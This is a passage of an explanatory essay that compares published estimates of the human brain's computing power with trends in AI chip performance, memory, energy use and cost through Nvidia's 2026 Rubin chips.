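Real neurons do more than add up their inputs and compare the total with a threshold. A dendrite can produce a local spike, so two inputs that arrive together on one branch may have much more effect than the same two inputs on different branches. In 2005 Kurzweil allowed 1,000 calculations per arriving spike to cover such effects, and got 10¹⁹ calculations per second as an upper bound for simulating a particular person's brain.

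In *Single Cortical Neurons as Deep Artificial Neural Networks* (2020), David Beniaguev, Idan Segev and Michael London tested how complicated a neuron is. They trained artificial neural networks to predict the output of a detailed computer model of a large neuron in a rat's cortex, millisecond by millisecond, from its inputs. This took a network with five to eight layers. When they removed the NMDA receptors, which do a lot to produce local spikes in dendrites, from the neuron model, a single hidden layer was enough. Carlsmith notes that their result could suggest about 10²¹ FLOP/s for the whole brain. That is 10¹⁰ FLOP/s per neuron, 10,000 times his own upper allowance.

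But the size of a successful network sets only an upper limit on the computation needed. In *The ELM Neuron*, Aaron Spieler and colleagues (2023) reproduced the behaviour of the same detailed model with fewer than 10,000 adjustable numbers, where the earlier network had millions. If each of those numbers takes about two operations per millisecond, one neuron needs around 2 × 10⁷ FLOP/s and 10¹¹ neurons need 2 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s. That is probably still too high for the whole brain, because the modelled neuron is one of the largest types in the cortex, and most of the brain's neurons are tiny cells with only a few inputs.

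The estimate fell by a factor of several hundred because someone found a better way to imitate the same cell, and it might fall further. It could also rise, since both groups imitated a computer model, which may leave out things that a living neuron does. Neuroscientists can't yet reliably measure how a neuron turns its inputs into outputs while an animal is behaving, and they don't know how much of that detail the animal uses. Neurons are noisy, and many seem to do overlapping jobs, so a program that did the work of a large group might not need to reproduce each neuron.

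In a 2015 blog post, Tim Dettmers gives dendrites a much larger role. He argues that dendritic spikes make each neuron similar to a small convolutional network, and calculates that the brain performs about 1.1 × 10²¹ FLOP/s. Nearly all of this comes from the cerebellum, a region at the back of the brain that holds most of its neurons. About 50 billion of those neurons are granule cells, and he gives each one a filter with 3 × 4 × 5 = 60 elements, for three branches on each of four dendrites over five time steps. The roughly 100 million Purkinje cells are far more complex, with about 100,000 synapses each, and he gives each of them a filter with 50,000 elements.

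Dettmers calls his figure a lower bound because it leaves out signalling by proteins, changes in which genes are active, and much else. But it seems much too high as an estimate of what the brain's work requires. He assumes that most neurons go through their cycle of receiving and firing 50 to 1,000 times per second, at least 50 times the rate Carlsmith uses. Relying on the cerebellum to estimate what thinking requires is also risky. In 2014, doctors in China described a 24-year-old woman with no cerebellum who had trouble with balance and speech but could walk and hold a conversation. If nearly all of the brain's useful computation happened in the cerebellum, you would expect her to have been far more disabled.

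Brains use a lot of energy, and animals have often struggled to find enough food, so Carlsmith argues that evolution should have removed any computation that wasn't worth the energy. This is a good reason to doubt that the brain is wildly wasteful. But evolution also worked within limits that don't bind an engineer, such as the size of the head and the genome, and he takes these as a reason to think that an engineer might do the same tasks with less computation.

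In Sandberg and Bostrom's estimates, the total grows quickly as a model gets more detailed. The next level of detail after the spiking network tracks voltages and ion channels in 10¹⁵ compartments, which are short stretches of neuron that each have a single voltage. At 1,000 FLOP per update and 10,000 updates per second, this takes 10²² FLOP/s. A model that also tracks the concentrations of 100 chemicals, in ten times as many compartments, would take 10²⁵ FLOP/s, and one that tracks individual molecules would take 10⁴³. In an informal poll at their workshop, the consensus was that emulation would need a level of detail between the spiking network and the model with chemical concentrations, although two participants thought it might need finer detail, at least at first.

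Sandberg and Bostrom set a higher requirement than Carlsmith because an emulation has to reproduce a particular brain, not just match its ability. The first emulations may also have to include a lot of unnecessary detail because their builders won't yet know what they can leave out. For a coarser model, whose units are groups of neurons, Sandberg and Bostrom's estimate is 10¹⁵.

### Scaling up from the eye

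Another way to avoid the question of what happens inside neurons is to find a part of the brain whose job a computer can already do. Moravec used the retina, the thin layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye. It sends its results to the rest of the brain along about a million fibres, and Moravec treats each fibre as reporting whether there is an edge or a movement in one small patch of the image. Robot vision programs took about 100 instructions to detect an edge or a movement, and the retina seems to process about ten images per second. Matching it would therefore take

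100 × 1,000,000 × 10 = 10⁹ instructions per second.

Moravec puts the brain's volume at 100,000 times the retina's, and so estimates that the whole brain performs 10¹⁴ instructions per second. Grace (2015) converts this to about 3 × 10¹³ FLOP/s, using a formula that Sandberg and Bostrom fitted to real computers.

Moravec assumes that the retina only detects edges and movement, but it also anticipates where moving things will be, adapts to changes in light, and can signal that something expected has failed to appear. He also assumes that the rest of the brain does about as much computation per cubic centimetre as the retina, although the retina is more specialised and less able to change with experience. His figure of 10¹⁴ instructions per second is for efficient programs that each do the job of about a thousand neurons. It isn't an estimate for simulating individual neurons, since it allows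 only 1,000 instructions per second for each one, which he says is probably too few.

The scaling from retina to brain is also weaker than it looks. Moravec gives the retina 100 million neurons and the brain 100 billion. That makes the ratio by neuron count 1,000, and with that ratio his method would give 10¹². His ratio by volume assumes a retina smaller than one square centimetre, but the usual figure for a human retina is about eleven. Correcting that would lower the ratio to a few thousand. But Carlsmith finds that scaling by mass, energy use, synapses and other measures gives ratios from 1,000 to a million.

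Moravec checked his estimate for the brain against chess. Deep Blue, which beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, processed chess moves as fast as a 3-million-MIPS computer would. That is a thirtieth of his estimate for the brain, and he thinks it plausible that Kasparov could apply about a thirtieth of his brainpower to chess. But nobody has measured that fraction. If it were one part in 3,000, the same match would imply a brain a hundred times as powerful as he estimated.

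More recent models of the retina suggest higher estimates. Researchers have trained neural networks to predict how the cells that feed the optic nerve will fire, and Carlsmith estimates that such networks would need 10¹³ to 10¹⁴ FLOP/s to cover a whole retina. Scaling this up to the whole brain gives 10¹⁶ to 10²⁰ FLOP/s. He treats this as weak evidence that his range is too low, because nobody has shown that doing what those cells do requires anywhere near that much computation.

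Carlsmith also made an estimate from the visual cortex, the region that processes signals from the eyes. An image-recognition program called EfficientNet-B2 uses about 10⁹ FLOP per image, so it needs 10¹⁰ FLOP/s to process ten images per second, roughly the rate at which people can recognise them. In his middle case, Carlsmith supposes that a program as good as a person would need 100 times more, or 10¹² FLOP/s. He also supposes that recognising images takes up 1% of the visual cortex's capacity, and that the visual cortex holds 1% to 10% of the brain's neurons. The program would then be doing 0.01% to 0.1% of the brain's work, which puts the whole brain at 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁶ FLOP/s. Other assumptions give him estimates from 10¹³ to 3 × 10¹⁷. He calls his values for the two main unknowns "very made-up", but the exercise shows that getting far above 10¹⁷ FLOP/s this way requires fairly extreme assumptions.

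### Estimates from energy and communication

A brain can't send more nerve impulses than it has energy for. Merkle (1989), in *Energy Limits to the Computational Power of the Human Brain*, used this to set a limit on its operations. Many axons have an insulating sheath with a gap about every millimetre, and an impulse jumps from gap to gap. Each jump discharges a stretch of membrane that works like a capacitor, so the energy is

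½CV² = ½ × (9 × 10⁻¹³ farads) × (0.11 volts)² ≈ 5 × 10⁻¹⁵ joules.

If 10 watts of the brain's power go into sending nerve impulses, the impulses can travel a total of at most 2 × 10¹⁵ millimetres per second. To convert this distance into synapse operations, Merkle had to guess how far apart the synapses are. A person can recognise an image in about 100 milliseconds, which is enough time for a signal to travel about 100 millimetres and cross at most 100 synapses in a row. He therefore assumed one synapse per millimetre, which gives 2 × 10¹⁵ synapse operations per second.

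This calculation uses reasonable physics but overestimates the distance between synapses. It bases the spacing on the route from the eye to the back of the head, which shows only how many synapses one signal crosses in sequence. An axon also branches and contacts many cells at once, and in the cortex it typically makes a synapse every few thousandths of a millimetre. The fine, uninsulated branches where this happens use more energy per millimetre, which offsets part of the error but probably not all of it. Merkle's result is close to Carlsmith's count of 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ arriving spikes per second, but this is partly luck.

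The laws of physics allow far more computation than this. An ideal computer that runs on 20 watts and erases bits as ordinary chips do could perform at most about 7 × 10²¹ FLOP/s. Carlsmith thinks it unlikely that matching the brain would take more than that.

His last method starts from how fast information moves around the brain. The research group AI Impacts borrowed a test for supercomputers that measures how quickly a machine can search outwards through a huge random network, following every link. The score is in traversed edges per second, or TEPS. A brain can't take the test, but AI Impacts' *Brain performance in TEPS* treats each synapse as a link and each arriving spike as one traversal:

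(1.8 to 3.2 × 10¹⁴ synapses) × (0.1 to 2 spikes per second) = 0.18 to 6.4 × 10¹⁴ TEPS.

The best supercomputer score in 2014 was 2.3 × 10¹³ TEPS, just inside the bottom of that range. The eight supercomputers that AI Impacts compared performed about 500 to 600 FLOP/s per TEPS. AI Impacts' *Brain performance in FLOPS* calculates that, at the same ratio, the brain would perform about 10¹⁶ to 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s.

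This estimate is less independent of other estimates than AI Impacts suggests. It multiplies synapses by firing rates, as Carlsmith's does, and then by a ratio taken from machines built mainly for arithmetic. There is no particular reason why a brain should need 500 operations for every signal it sends. Paul Christiano, who advised Open Philanthropy, also compared communication in brains and computers, and his loose estimate suggests 10¹⁴ FLOP/s or less.

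### The estimates side by side

| Estimate | Claim about the brain behind it | Operations per second |
|---|---|---|
| Merkle, from the retina | Each fibre from the eye reports a simple comparison of nearby points, and the rest of the brain works at a similar rate | 10¹² to 10¹⁴ additions |
| Moravec, from the retina | The retina detects edges and movement, and the rest of the brain does similar work per unit of volume | 10¹⁴ instructions |
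| Merkle, from energy | Impulses cost 5 × 10⁻¹⁵ joules per millimetre and meet one synapse per millimetre | At most 2 × 10¹⁵ synapse operations |
| Carlsmith, from mechanisms | Spikes and synapses do most of the work, and neurons fire 0.1 to 1 times per second | 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP |
| Carlsmith, from the visual cortex | Recognising images takes up a small, guessed share of the cortex | 10¹³ to 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP |
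| Kurzweil | Every connection performs 200 calculations per second | 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations |
| AI Impacts, from communication | Spikes between neurons carry most of the traffic, and brains balance traffic and arithmetic as supercomputers do | 10¹⁶ to 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP |
| Carlsmith, from networks that model the retina | The retina's output is as hard to produce as those networks are large | 10¹⁶ to 10²⁰ FLOP |
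| Sandberg and Bostrom, spiking network | The state of every synapse matters at every millisecond | 10¹⁸ FLOP (10¹⁹ by their own factors) |
| Dettmers | Dendritic spikes make each neuron a small convolutional network, and the cerebellum does most of the computing | 10²¹ FLOP |
| Beniaguev and colleagues' network, for every neuron | Behaviour depends on each neuron's full response to its inputs | About 10²¹ FLOP |
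| Sandberg and Bostrom, finer detail | Ion channels matter, or chemical concentrations as well | 10²² or 10²⁵ FLOP |

AI Impacts reports published estimates from 10¹² to 10²⁸. The highest figure appears to come from a single entry in Sandberg and Bostrom's list, an estimate by the physicist Jack Tuszynski that treats parts of the cell's internal skeleton as bits. Carlsmith reads the same source as giving 10²¹, so this widely repeated upper limit may overstate its source's figure by a factor of ten million, even if the source is right about cells.

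Carlsmith thinks 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is more likely than not enough to match the human brain, and he gives less than a 10% chance that more than 10²¹ FLOP/s is needed. These figures differ by a factor of a million, so even someone who accepts both probabilities should take 10¹⁷ or 10¹⁸ seriously. Carlsmith is a philosopher by training, and he warns that the experts he spoke to may have been more sympathetic to low estimates than the field as a whole.

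Carlsmith's central figure of 10¹⁵ still seems sensible for equal ability. Most of the much higher estimates describe what it would take to copy the brain's parts in detail, and nobody has shown that any mental task requires a copy that detailed. But nobody has replaced a whole visual cortex with a program either, so the case for 10¹⁵ depends on judgements about which details matter. Whether a computer matches the brain's speed depends on which estimate is used. Frontier comfortably exceeds Carlsmith's central figure but falls short of Dettmers's by a factor of about 600.

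### Memory and bandwidth

All of these figures are based on the assumption that the computer can store the data it needs and fetch it in time. Moravec assumes that each of 10¹⁴ synapses holds about one byte, for a total of 100 terabytes. Sandberg and Bostrom's spiking network needs 8,000 terabytes, because they count 10¹⁵ synapses and give each one eight bytes, four of which record which neurons it connects. Adding chemical concentrations would take a million terabytes.

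Memory may be harder to provide than arithmetic. Nvidia's H100, a graphics chip released in 2022, performs about 10¹⁵ FLOP/s at the low precision common in AI and has 80 gigabytes of fast memory. One H100 would therefore meet Carlsmith's central estimate for computation, but 1,250 would be needed to hold Moravec's 100 terabytes and 100,000 to hold Sandberg and Bostrom's 8,000 terabytes.

A person may remember far less than the number of synapses suggests. The psychologist Thomas Landauer (not the physicist whose name is on the Landauer limit) analyzed experiments in which people read text, looked at pictures or listened to music, and were later tested on what they remembered. The tests could detect vague memories, and he allowed for lucky guesses by comparing the results with those of people new to the material. *How Many Bytes in Human Memory?* (Merkle, 1988) describes his finding that people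 retained about two bits per second whatever the material was. Over a lifetime that comes to a little over 10⁹ bits, or a few hundred megabytes. John von Neumann had earlier arrived at 10²⁰ bits by counting every nerve impulse in a lifetime.

Landauer's result is good evidence that people store few facts compared with their number of synapses, but Merkle goes too far in concluding that a machine with human skills might need little more hardware than people had in 1988. A program with human abilities would have to store much more than facts. Landauer measured what people could recall or recognise from material they had just studied. His figure leaves out skills such as riding a bicycle, and tests of this kind can't detect the information a brain uses to see or to understand speech.

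Bandwidth, the rate at which a computer can move data, is a separate limit. If 10¹⁴ spikes arrive at synapses each second and the computer reads one byte for each, it has to read 100 terabytes per second. An H100 can read a little over three terabytes per second from its own memory, so this would take about 30 chips, and the chips would also have to send results to one another. A program that updates every synapse at regular intervals needs far more bandwidth. Sandberg and Bostrom list an estimate of 256,000 terabytes per second by John Fiala, who assumed an update every ten milliseconds. Reading data at that rate would take about 76,000 H100s.

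In data collected by Sandberg and Bostrom, the amount of memory a dollar buys grew tenfold every 4.8 years, while memory access took about 19 years to become ten times faster. They suggest that a brain emulation may therefore need many small processors, each with its own memory, rather than a few very powerful ones.

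## What still improves in computing hardware as Moore's law slows

Arithmetic has become cheaper much faster than memory has, mostly because of how transistors shrink. For about three decades, smaller transistors were faster and cheaper and used less power. All three benefits have since weakened, at different times and for different reasons.

### What slowed down

In 1974 Robert Dennard and colleagues at IBM worked out what happens when engineers shrink every dimension of a transistor by a factor k and lower its voltage by the same factor. With k = 1.4, which halves the area:

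1. About twice as many transistors (k²) fit in the same space.
2. Each one's capacitance C, the charge it takes per volt, falls by k.
3. Switching takes energy proportional to CV², so that falls by k³, or about 2.7.
4. Each transistor can switch k times as often.
5. Power is energy per switch times switches per second, so power per transistor falls by k³/k = k². With k² times as many transistors, the heat from each square millimetre stays the same.

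This rule failed around 2005 because the voltage stopped falling. A transistor turns on at a threshold voltage, but it leaks a little current even when it is off. At room temperature, lowering the threshold by 70 to 100 millivolts raises the leakage about tenfold, and with hundreds of millions of transistors, leakage came to make up a large part of the power a chip used. Supply voltages had fallen from 5 volts to little more than 1, and twenty years later they are still around 0.7. At a fixed voltage, step 3 saves only a factor of k. A chip with twice as many transistors at the same speed then gives off 1.4 times as much heat per square millimetre.

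Chipmakers stopped raising clock speeds and put more processors on each chip instead. This approach worked well for graphics chips, which do thousands of similar calculations in parallel. The research group Epoch AI cites a study that found the speed of graphics chips doubled every 2.4 years from 2006 to 2017.

Memory cells stopped shrinking later. The fast memory inside a processor, called SRAM, stores each bit in six transistors that have to match closely, but very small transistors vary more from one to the next. When TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most advanced chips, moved from its 5-nanometre generation to its 3-nanometre one, it fit about 60% more logic into the same area, but the memory cell in the main 3-nanometre process stayed at about 0.021 square micrometres. The 2-nanometre generation, in production since late 2025, reduces the cell to about 0.0175 square micrometres,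 a 17% reduction in five years.

The names of chip generations no longer describe any real dimension. In 2017 Aimone expected perhaps two or three more generations before transistors stopped shrinking. TSMC has released four since then, though each has brought smaller gains than earlier generations did.

New generations of chips also cost more to make. A leading chip factory cost one or two billion dollars in the late 1990s and about 20 billion by the early 2020s. TSMC doesn't publish its prices, but trade reports put a 3-nanometre wafer (the disc of silicon that holds many chips) near $20,000 and a 2-nanometre one near $30,000. TSMC claims that the 2-nanometre process fits about 15% more transistors in the same area. If these figures are right, each transistor costs about 30% more than in the 3-nanometre generation.

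The last problem is moving data. In 2014, Mark Horowitz of Stanford published a table of the energy used by operations on chips of the 45-nanometre generation. Multiplying two 32-bit numbers took about 4 picojoules (trillionths of a joule). Reading 64 bits from a small memory beside the arithmetic took 10, reading them from a one-megabyte memory took 100, and fetching them from separate memory chips took 1,300 to 2,600. Shrinking helps the arithmetic much more than the wires, because a wire half as wide and half as thick has four times the resistance per millimetre. Delay along a bare wire also grows with the square of its length. Designers can make it grow in proportion to length by adding amplifiers along the wire, but these use power too.

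An H100 chip can do about 300 sixteen-bit operations in the time it takes to read one byte from its main memory. A chatbot produces text in tokens, pieces about the length of a short word. To produce one token for one user, the chip reads each weight it needs, usually one or two bytes, and does two operations with it. Its arithmetic circuits would be idle more than 99% of the time. Companies reduce this idle time by generating replies for many users at once, so the chip can use each weight for all of them after reading it once.

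### Where the gains come from now

Aimone asked whether brain-inspired computing would bring a one-time gain or one that could keep growing. The same question applies to every hardware improvement, since only a gain that engineers can repeat will keep a trend going.

Transistors are still shrinking, but slowly. As of April 2025, TSMC planned to begin producing its A14 generation of chips in 2028. The company promises that A14 will use up to 30% less power than the 2-nanometre generation at the same speed and fit over 20% more logic in the same area. Spread over three years, that power saving would give at most 13% more work per watt each year.

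Smaller number formats have brought much larger gains. A 16-bit number takes half as much memory and data traffic as a 32-bit one, and multiplying it takes less than half the circuitry. Neural networks tolerate the extra rounding well, so chipmakers went from 32 bits to 16, then 8, then 4. Four bits can represent only 16 values, so Nvidia gives each block of 16 numbers a shared eight-bit scale factor, which raises the average storage to 4.5 bits per number. After four bits, the format can be halved at most twice more. Microsoft researchers have trained experimental language models whose weights take only three values, but companies that serve large models are more cautious. When the research firm SemiAnalysis tested DeepSeek V4, a Chinese language model, most of the setups used four-bit weights in one part of the network and eight-bit weights in the attention layers, which relate each token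 to earlier ones.

Matrix units, circuits that multiply whole blocks of numbers at a time, were another large gain. Nvidia's first, in the V100 chip of 2017, did 64 multiplications in one step, so the chip had far fewer instructions to fetch and decode. According to Epoch AI's *Machine Learning Trends*, switching from ordinary 32-bit arithmetic to 16-bit matrix units made chips about ten times faster. This gain can't be repeated, because almost all the arithmetic in a neural network already goes through matrix units.

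Stacked memory shortens the distance data travels between memory and processor. Manufacturers stack memory chips right next to the processor and connect them to it with thousands of short wires. Moving the memory closer was a one-time gain, but manufacturers have since added more layers and faster connections, so stacked memory keeps improving. Epoch AI found that memory capacity and bandwidth doubled every four years, while arithmetic performance doubled every 2.3 years. Bandwidth has grown faster in Nvidia's best chips, from 0.9 terabytes per second in the V100 to 8 in the GB300 of 2025, doubling about every two and a half years.

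Packaging, which joins several pieces of silicon into one chip, is why transistor counts still seem to be growing fast. Factories can't print a single piece much larger than 800 square millimetres, and the H100 nearly fills that area with 80 billion transistors. Its successor, Blackwell, came out about two years later with 208 billion, well ahead of Moore's law, but it consists of two pieces with 104 billion each, only 30% more than the H100. Manufacturers can and will join more pieces, but each one has to be made and powered, so packaging improves a chip's speed much more than its performance per dollar or per watt.

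Specialised chips give up flexibility to do one kind of work cheaply. This usually brings a one-time gain for each kind of work, and designers can specialise again when the work changes. Neuromorphic chips are a more radical attempt at specialisation. In data from Epoch AI, Google's TPU v6e offers about 2.5 times as much arithmetic per dollar as Nvidia's GB300. This overstates Google's advantage, because the TPU figure uses what Google pays its manufacturing partners, while the GB300 figure uses what customers pay. Nvidia keeps around three-quarters of its revenue as gross profit, so stronger competition could make computing considerably cheaper without any technical progress.

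Better software can get more work out of the same chips. Zhao, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Insights into DeepSeek-V3*, argue for designing models and hardware together. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion weights but uses only 37 billion of them for each token. It also compresses the data it stores about earlier text to about 70 kilobytes per token, compared with over 500 for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. Both choices reduce the data the chips have to move.

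It is harder to say how long software will keep improving. Epoch AI estimates that better methods have improved language models as much as doubling computing power every 5 to 14 months would have. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites an estimate that the cost of solving problems fell 24.5-fold a year for one set of mathematics questions, but only 3.2-fold for a harder set. This wide spread suggests that software has no single rate of progress. These gains also apply to particular programs, so they make it cheaper to reach the same ability but don't raise a machine's speed in FLOP/s.

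### Measured rates, and how much of the growth is spending

Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025), in *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, collected data on about 500 AI supercomputers that came into use between 2019 and early 2025. The leading machines became 2.5 times as fast each year. About half of this growth came from using more chips and half from faster chips. The chips in these leading machines improved faster than AI chips in general, probably because the owners bought the best ones.

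| What was measured | Growth per year | Doubling time | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed of one chip, same number format | 35% | 2.3 years | Epoch AI |
| Speed per chip in leading AI supercomputers | 60% | 1.5 years | Pilz and colleagues |
| Arithmetic per dollar, chips sold 2023–2025 | 49% | 1.7 years | Epoch AI |
| Arithmetic per watt, leading chips to 2024 | 40% | 2 years | Epoch AI |
| Arithmetic per watt, leading AI supercomputers | 34% | 2.4 years | Pilz and colleagues |
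| Memory capacity and bandwidth per chip | 19% | 4 years | Epoch AI |
| Number of chips in leading AI supercomputers | 60% | 1.5 years | Pilz and colleagues |
| Hardware cost of leading AI supercomputers | 90% | About 1 year | Pilz and colleagues |
| Power needs of leading AI supercomputers | 100% | About 1 year | Pilz and colleagues |
| Speed of leading AI supercomputers | 150% | 9 months | Pilz and colleagues |

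If speed grows 2.5-fold a year and cost 1.9-fold, speed per dollar grows by about 30%. On a logarithmic scale, about 70% of the growth in speed came from spending more. Sales figures also show spending growing faster than performance per dollar. Epoch AI estimates that quarterly spending on AI chips rose from under $4 billion at the start of 2023 to $60 billion at the end of 2025, a factor of 16. Over the same period, the arithmetic each dollar bought rose by a factor of 2.5.

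Spending can keep increasing computing power only while there is enough money and electricity. Pilz and colleagues project that the leading machine in June 2030 will use two million chips, cost $200 billion and draw 9 gigawatts if the trends hold. They think the industry can probably supply the chips and the money, but that 9 gigawatts, the output of about nine nuclear reactors, is more than any industrial site uses today. A company could avoid needing that much power in one place by spreading a training run over several sites. SemiAnalysis counts 60 gigawatts of data centres under construction and expects more than 50 gigawatts to be added in 2027, though it is less sure about 2028 because of a freeze on permits in Texas.

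Gains per dollar and per watt show no obvious slowdown. An older analysis, Epoch AI's *Trends in machine learning hardware*, estimated that arithmetic per dollar doubled every 2.1 years for machine-learning chips and arithmetic per watt every 3 years. Newer estimates show faster growth in both. Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024) covers the leading chips, including the H100, which delivers 1.4 × 10¹² FLOP/s per watt.

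However, the 49% a year is an average over a very uneven period. Arithmetic per dollar grew at only 6% a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled as Blackwell chips replaced older ones. Epoch AI's 90% confidence interval is 36% to 66%. The figures come from manufacturers' specifications rather than tests, so the improvement may be smaller in practice. On paper, Blackwell's GB200 gives 1.76 times as much arithmetic per dollar as an H100 at its 2025 price. The think tank IFP estimates that advanced chips of the H100's generation reach about 70% of Blackwell's price-performance in training, which makes Blackwell only about 1.4 times as good. Patel and Nishball (2025) also warn in *H100 vs GB200 NVL72 Training Benchmarks* that the comparison is less simple than Nvidia suggests, partly because of unreliable hardware.

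### Dettmers and Fu on whether chips have stopped improving

Dettmers thinks these trends are nearly over, and his December 2025 essay gives a more specific argument than most such predictions. It starts with the difficulty of moving data. Processors have several levels of nearby memory, called caches. These are all built with the same technology, but the larger ones are slower because signals have to travel further. As transistors shrink, arithmetic circuits need less space relative to memory, until memory fills almost the whole chip. He says a company could easily build a chip capable of 10¹⁹ operations per second, but could not supply it with enough data to be useful.

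Dettmers then claims that performance per cost peaked around 2018, and that the gains since have come from features that engineers can add only once. He lists 16-bit numbers, matrix units, stacked memory, a circuit that copies blocks of data in the background, 8-bit numbers and 4-bit numbers. Dettmers did much of the research on small number formats. He believes that any further change will save memory but reduce speed, or the reverse. He expects somewhat better stacked memory and cheaper packaging. He also sees some room to improve how a whole rack of chips works together, especially in moving the data a chatbot stores about earlier text between chips, but he thinks these gains will run out in 2026 or 2027.

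The claim matters to him because he thinks steady progress in any field takes exponentially growing resources. While chips improved exponentially, AI companies could get steady progress at a roughly steady cost. If chips stop improving, the cost has to grow exponentially, and he expects that growth to become physically infeasible in one or two years.

Dan Fu, a computer scientist at the University of California, San Diego, and the computing company Together AI, replied the same month. Together AI's *Research POV* (2025) summarises his argument that leading training runs use only about 20% of the arithmetic their chips could do, and that inference (running a finished model) often uses less than 10%. Better software and four-bit training could therefore bring the next tenfold improvement. He adds that current models don't yet reflect what the newest clusters of over 100,000 chips can do, because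 companies trained them on older hardware. In The MAD Podcast's *The End of GPU Scaling?* (2026), a debate between the two men, Fu also argues that AI agents can already help write the low-level programs that determine how well a chip is used.

Dettmers is wrong about the peak if "performance" means arithmetic. Epoch AI finds that the GB300 offers about 37 times as much arithmetic per dollar as Nvidia's P100 of 2016, after inflation. The V100 is a fairer baseline for testing his date because it already had 16-bit matrix units and stacked memory. It sold for about $10,000 in 2017, or $13,000 in 2025 dollars. By Epoch AI's measure, which multiplies operations by the number of bits in each, the GB300 gives about nine times as much per dollar as the V100, partly because its four-bit arithmetic is especially fast. In 16-bit arithmetic alone, the gain is about sixfold in eight years, or 26% a year,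 which none of the later features on his list can explain.

He has a better case if performance means how fast a chip can get data. The GB300 reads its memory about nine times as fast as the V100 but costs over three times as much, so memory bandwidth per dollar has risen a little less than threefold in eight years. A program limited by memory bandwidth has gained no more than that per dollar, unless it also switched to numbers stored in fewer bits.

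Energy use also supports his claim. The GB300 does about 2.5 × 10¹⁵ sixteen-bit operations per second on 1,400 watts, or 1.8 × 10¹² per watt. The H100, released three years earlier, did 1.4 × 10¹² per watt. So most of the gains per watt that Nvidia advertises for Blackwell come from using numbers with fewer bits or from connecting the chips better.

Fu's 20% is real but depends on what you divide by. DeepSeek reported that it trained V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens in about 2.7 million chip-hours. Training takes roughly six operations for each weight in use and each token, so the run took

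6 × (3.7 × 10¹⁰) × (1.48 × 10¹³) ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP,

or about 3.4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s on each chip. This is 17% of the chip's maximum speed with 8-bit numbers, but 34% of its maximum with 16-bit ones. Part of Fu's unused capacity therefore exists because 8-bit arithmetic doubled the maximum speed on paper and did much less for the speed of actual training.

Even perfect software could only raise utilization from 20% to 100%, a one-time fivefold gain equal to about four years of growth at 49% a year. Reaching 40% seems more realistic. Inference appears to have more room for improvement, but its utilization is low largely because of the problem Dettmers describes. The arithmetic circuits spend most of their time waiting for weights to arrive from memory. Software can reduce the waiting, as DeepSeek's compressed notes do. But a chip that uses 5% of its arithmetic capacity may already be using most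 of its memory bandwidth, which would leave much less room for improvement than one would infer from Fu's figure.

Dettmers's point about the lag is well supported. In Epoch AI's data, Blackwell chips first accounted for more than half of spending in the second quarter of 2025, and data centres need time to install chips before anyone can train a model on them. Vladimir Nesov, writing on an internet forum, argues that the size of the models companies offer also depends on how much memory a connected group of chips has. He thought that Google's Ironwood chips, with 50 terabytes in a group of 256, might allow models about ten times larger by the end of 2026 or the start of 2027. If so, AI could keep improving for a year or two after chips stop improving, which would delay the slowdown Dettmers expects but not prevent it.

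### The chips of 2026

Rubin, Nvidia's next generation of chips, is the first real test of both positions. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia expects to sell $20 billion of Vera Rubin systems in Q3* reports that the first racks shipped for revenue in August 2026. Each rack has 72 Rubin chips and 20.7 terabytes of stacked memory, according to Asianet Newsable's *Super Micro Starts Shipping Nvidia Vera Rubin NVL72 Racks*.

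Rubin's large gains over the GB300 are in the smallest number format, as Dettmers would expect. A Rubin chip does 35 × 10¹⁵ four-bit operations per second in training and up to 50 × 10¹⁵ in inference, according to the final specifications in ServerNews' *NVIDIA скорректировала характеристики GPU Rubin, снизив пропускную способность HBM4 и NVLink*. The GB300 does 15 × 10¹⁵. In TF32, an older and more precise format, the rate rises only from about 1.25 × 10¹⁵ to 2 × 10¹⁵. Rubin also uses more power, 1,800 to 2,300 watts per chip according to trade reports, so its TF32 performance per watt is at most about a quarter higher than the GB300's and may be no higher.

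Memory bandwidth kept up this time, rising from 8 to 19.2 terabytes per second, though Nvidia had planned 22. Nvidia also cut the speed of the links between chips by 17%, but left the planned arithmetic speed unchanged. Memory capacity per chip did not grow.

Prices are uncertain. Tom's Hardware gives estimates of $5 million to $7.8 million for a rack, and people often put a GB300 rack, which also has 72 chips, near $4 million. At those prices, a dollar buys between 20% and 90% more four-bit arithmetic for training than it did a year earlier. The middle of that range is close to Epoch AI's trend.

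Nvidia's own claims are far higher. In July 2026 the company said that a Rubin rack produces roughly 10 times as many tokens per megawatt as its current Blackwell rack (Hsiao, 2026, *Nvidia details AI rack strategy with Vera Rubin NVL72*). A month later it raised this to as much as 30 times the GB300's output on coding work by AI agents (Koparkar, 2026, *Up to 30x More Work Per Watt*). Nvidia made those measurements itself. SemiAnalysis, which modelled data centre revenue, estimates that Rubin would earn 39% more per gigawatt than the best GB300 setup, according to Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Rises Premarket*. But the same analysis estimates that Rubin produces up to 67 times as many tokens per dollar when each user receives 170 tokens per second.

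These results can all be true. A rack must serve fewer people at once to give each one faster replies, and at some speed an older rack can serve hardly anyone, so the ratio between the new rack's output and the old one's becomes enormous. The 39% is a better guide to general progress because it compares Rubin with the GB300 setup that earns the most. The larger ratios matter to customers who need very fast replies, and agents that take hundreds of steps in sequence often need them.

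Much of this gain comes from how the chips in a rack work together, where Dettmers thought there was still room to improve. His deadline of 2026 or 2027 hasn't passed, so Rubin doesn't refute him on that point. The generation after Rubin will be a better test, because Nvidia has already moved to four-bit numbers and would need to get most of its next improvement elsewhere.

Forecasts depend heavily on which of these rates they use. A hundredfold gain in arithmetic per dollar takes under 12 years at 49% a year, but 20 years at the 26% annual rate for 16-bit arithmetic since the V100.

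## The brain's twenty watts and the energy limits of silicon

The physicist Lawrence Krauss expected computers to take about 120 years to match the brain's efficiency. He estimated that a machine with a human mind's capacity would use 10 terawatts, within a factor of two of all the power humanity was using in 2015, and that the brain uses 10 watts. Efficiency would therefore have to improve by a factor of 10¹², which is about 40 doublings (2⁴⁰), at three years per doubling.

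### Where the ten terawatts came from

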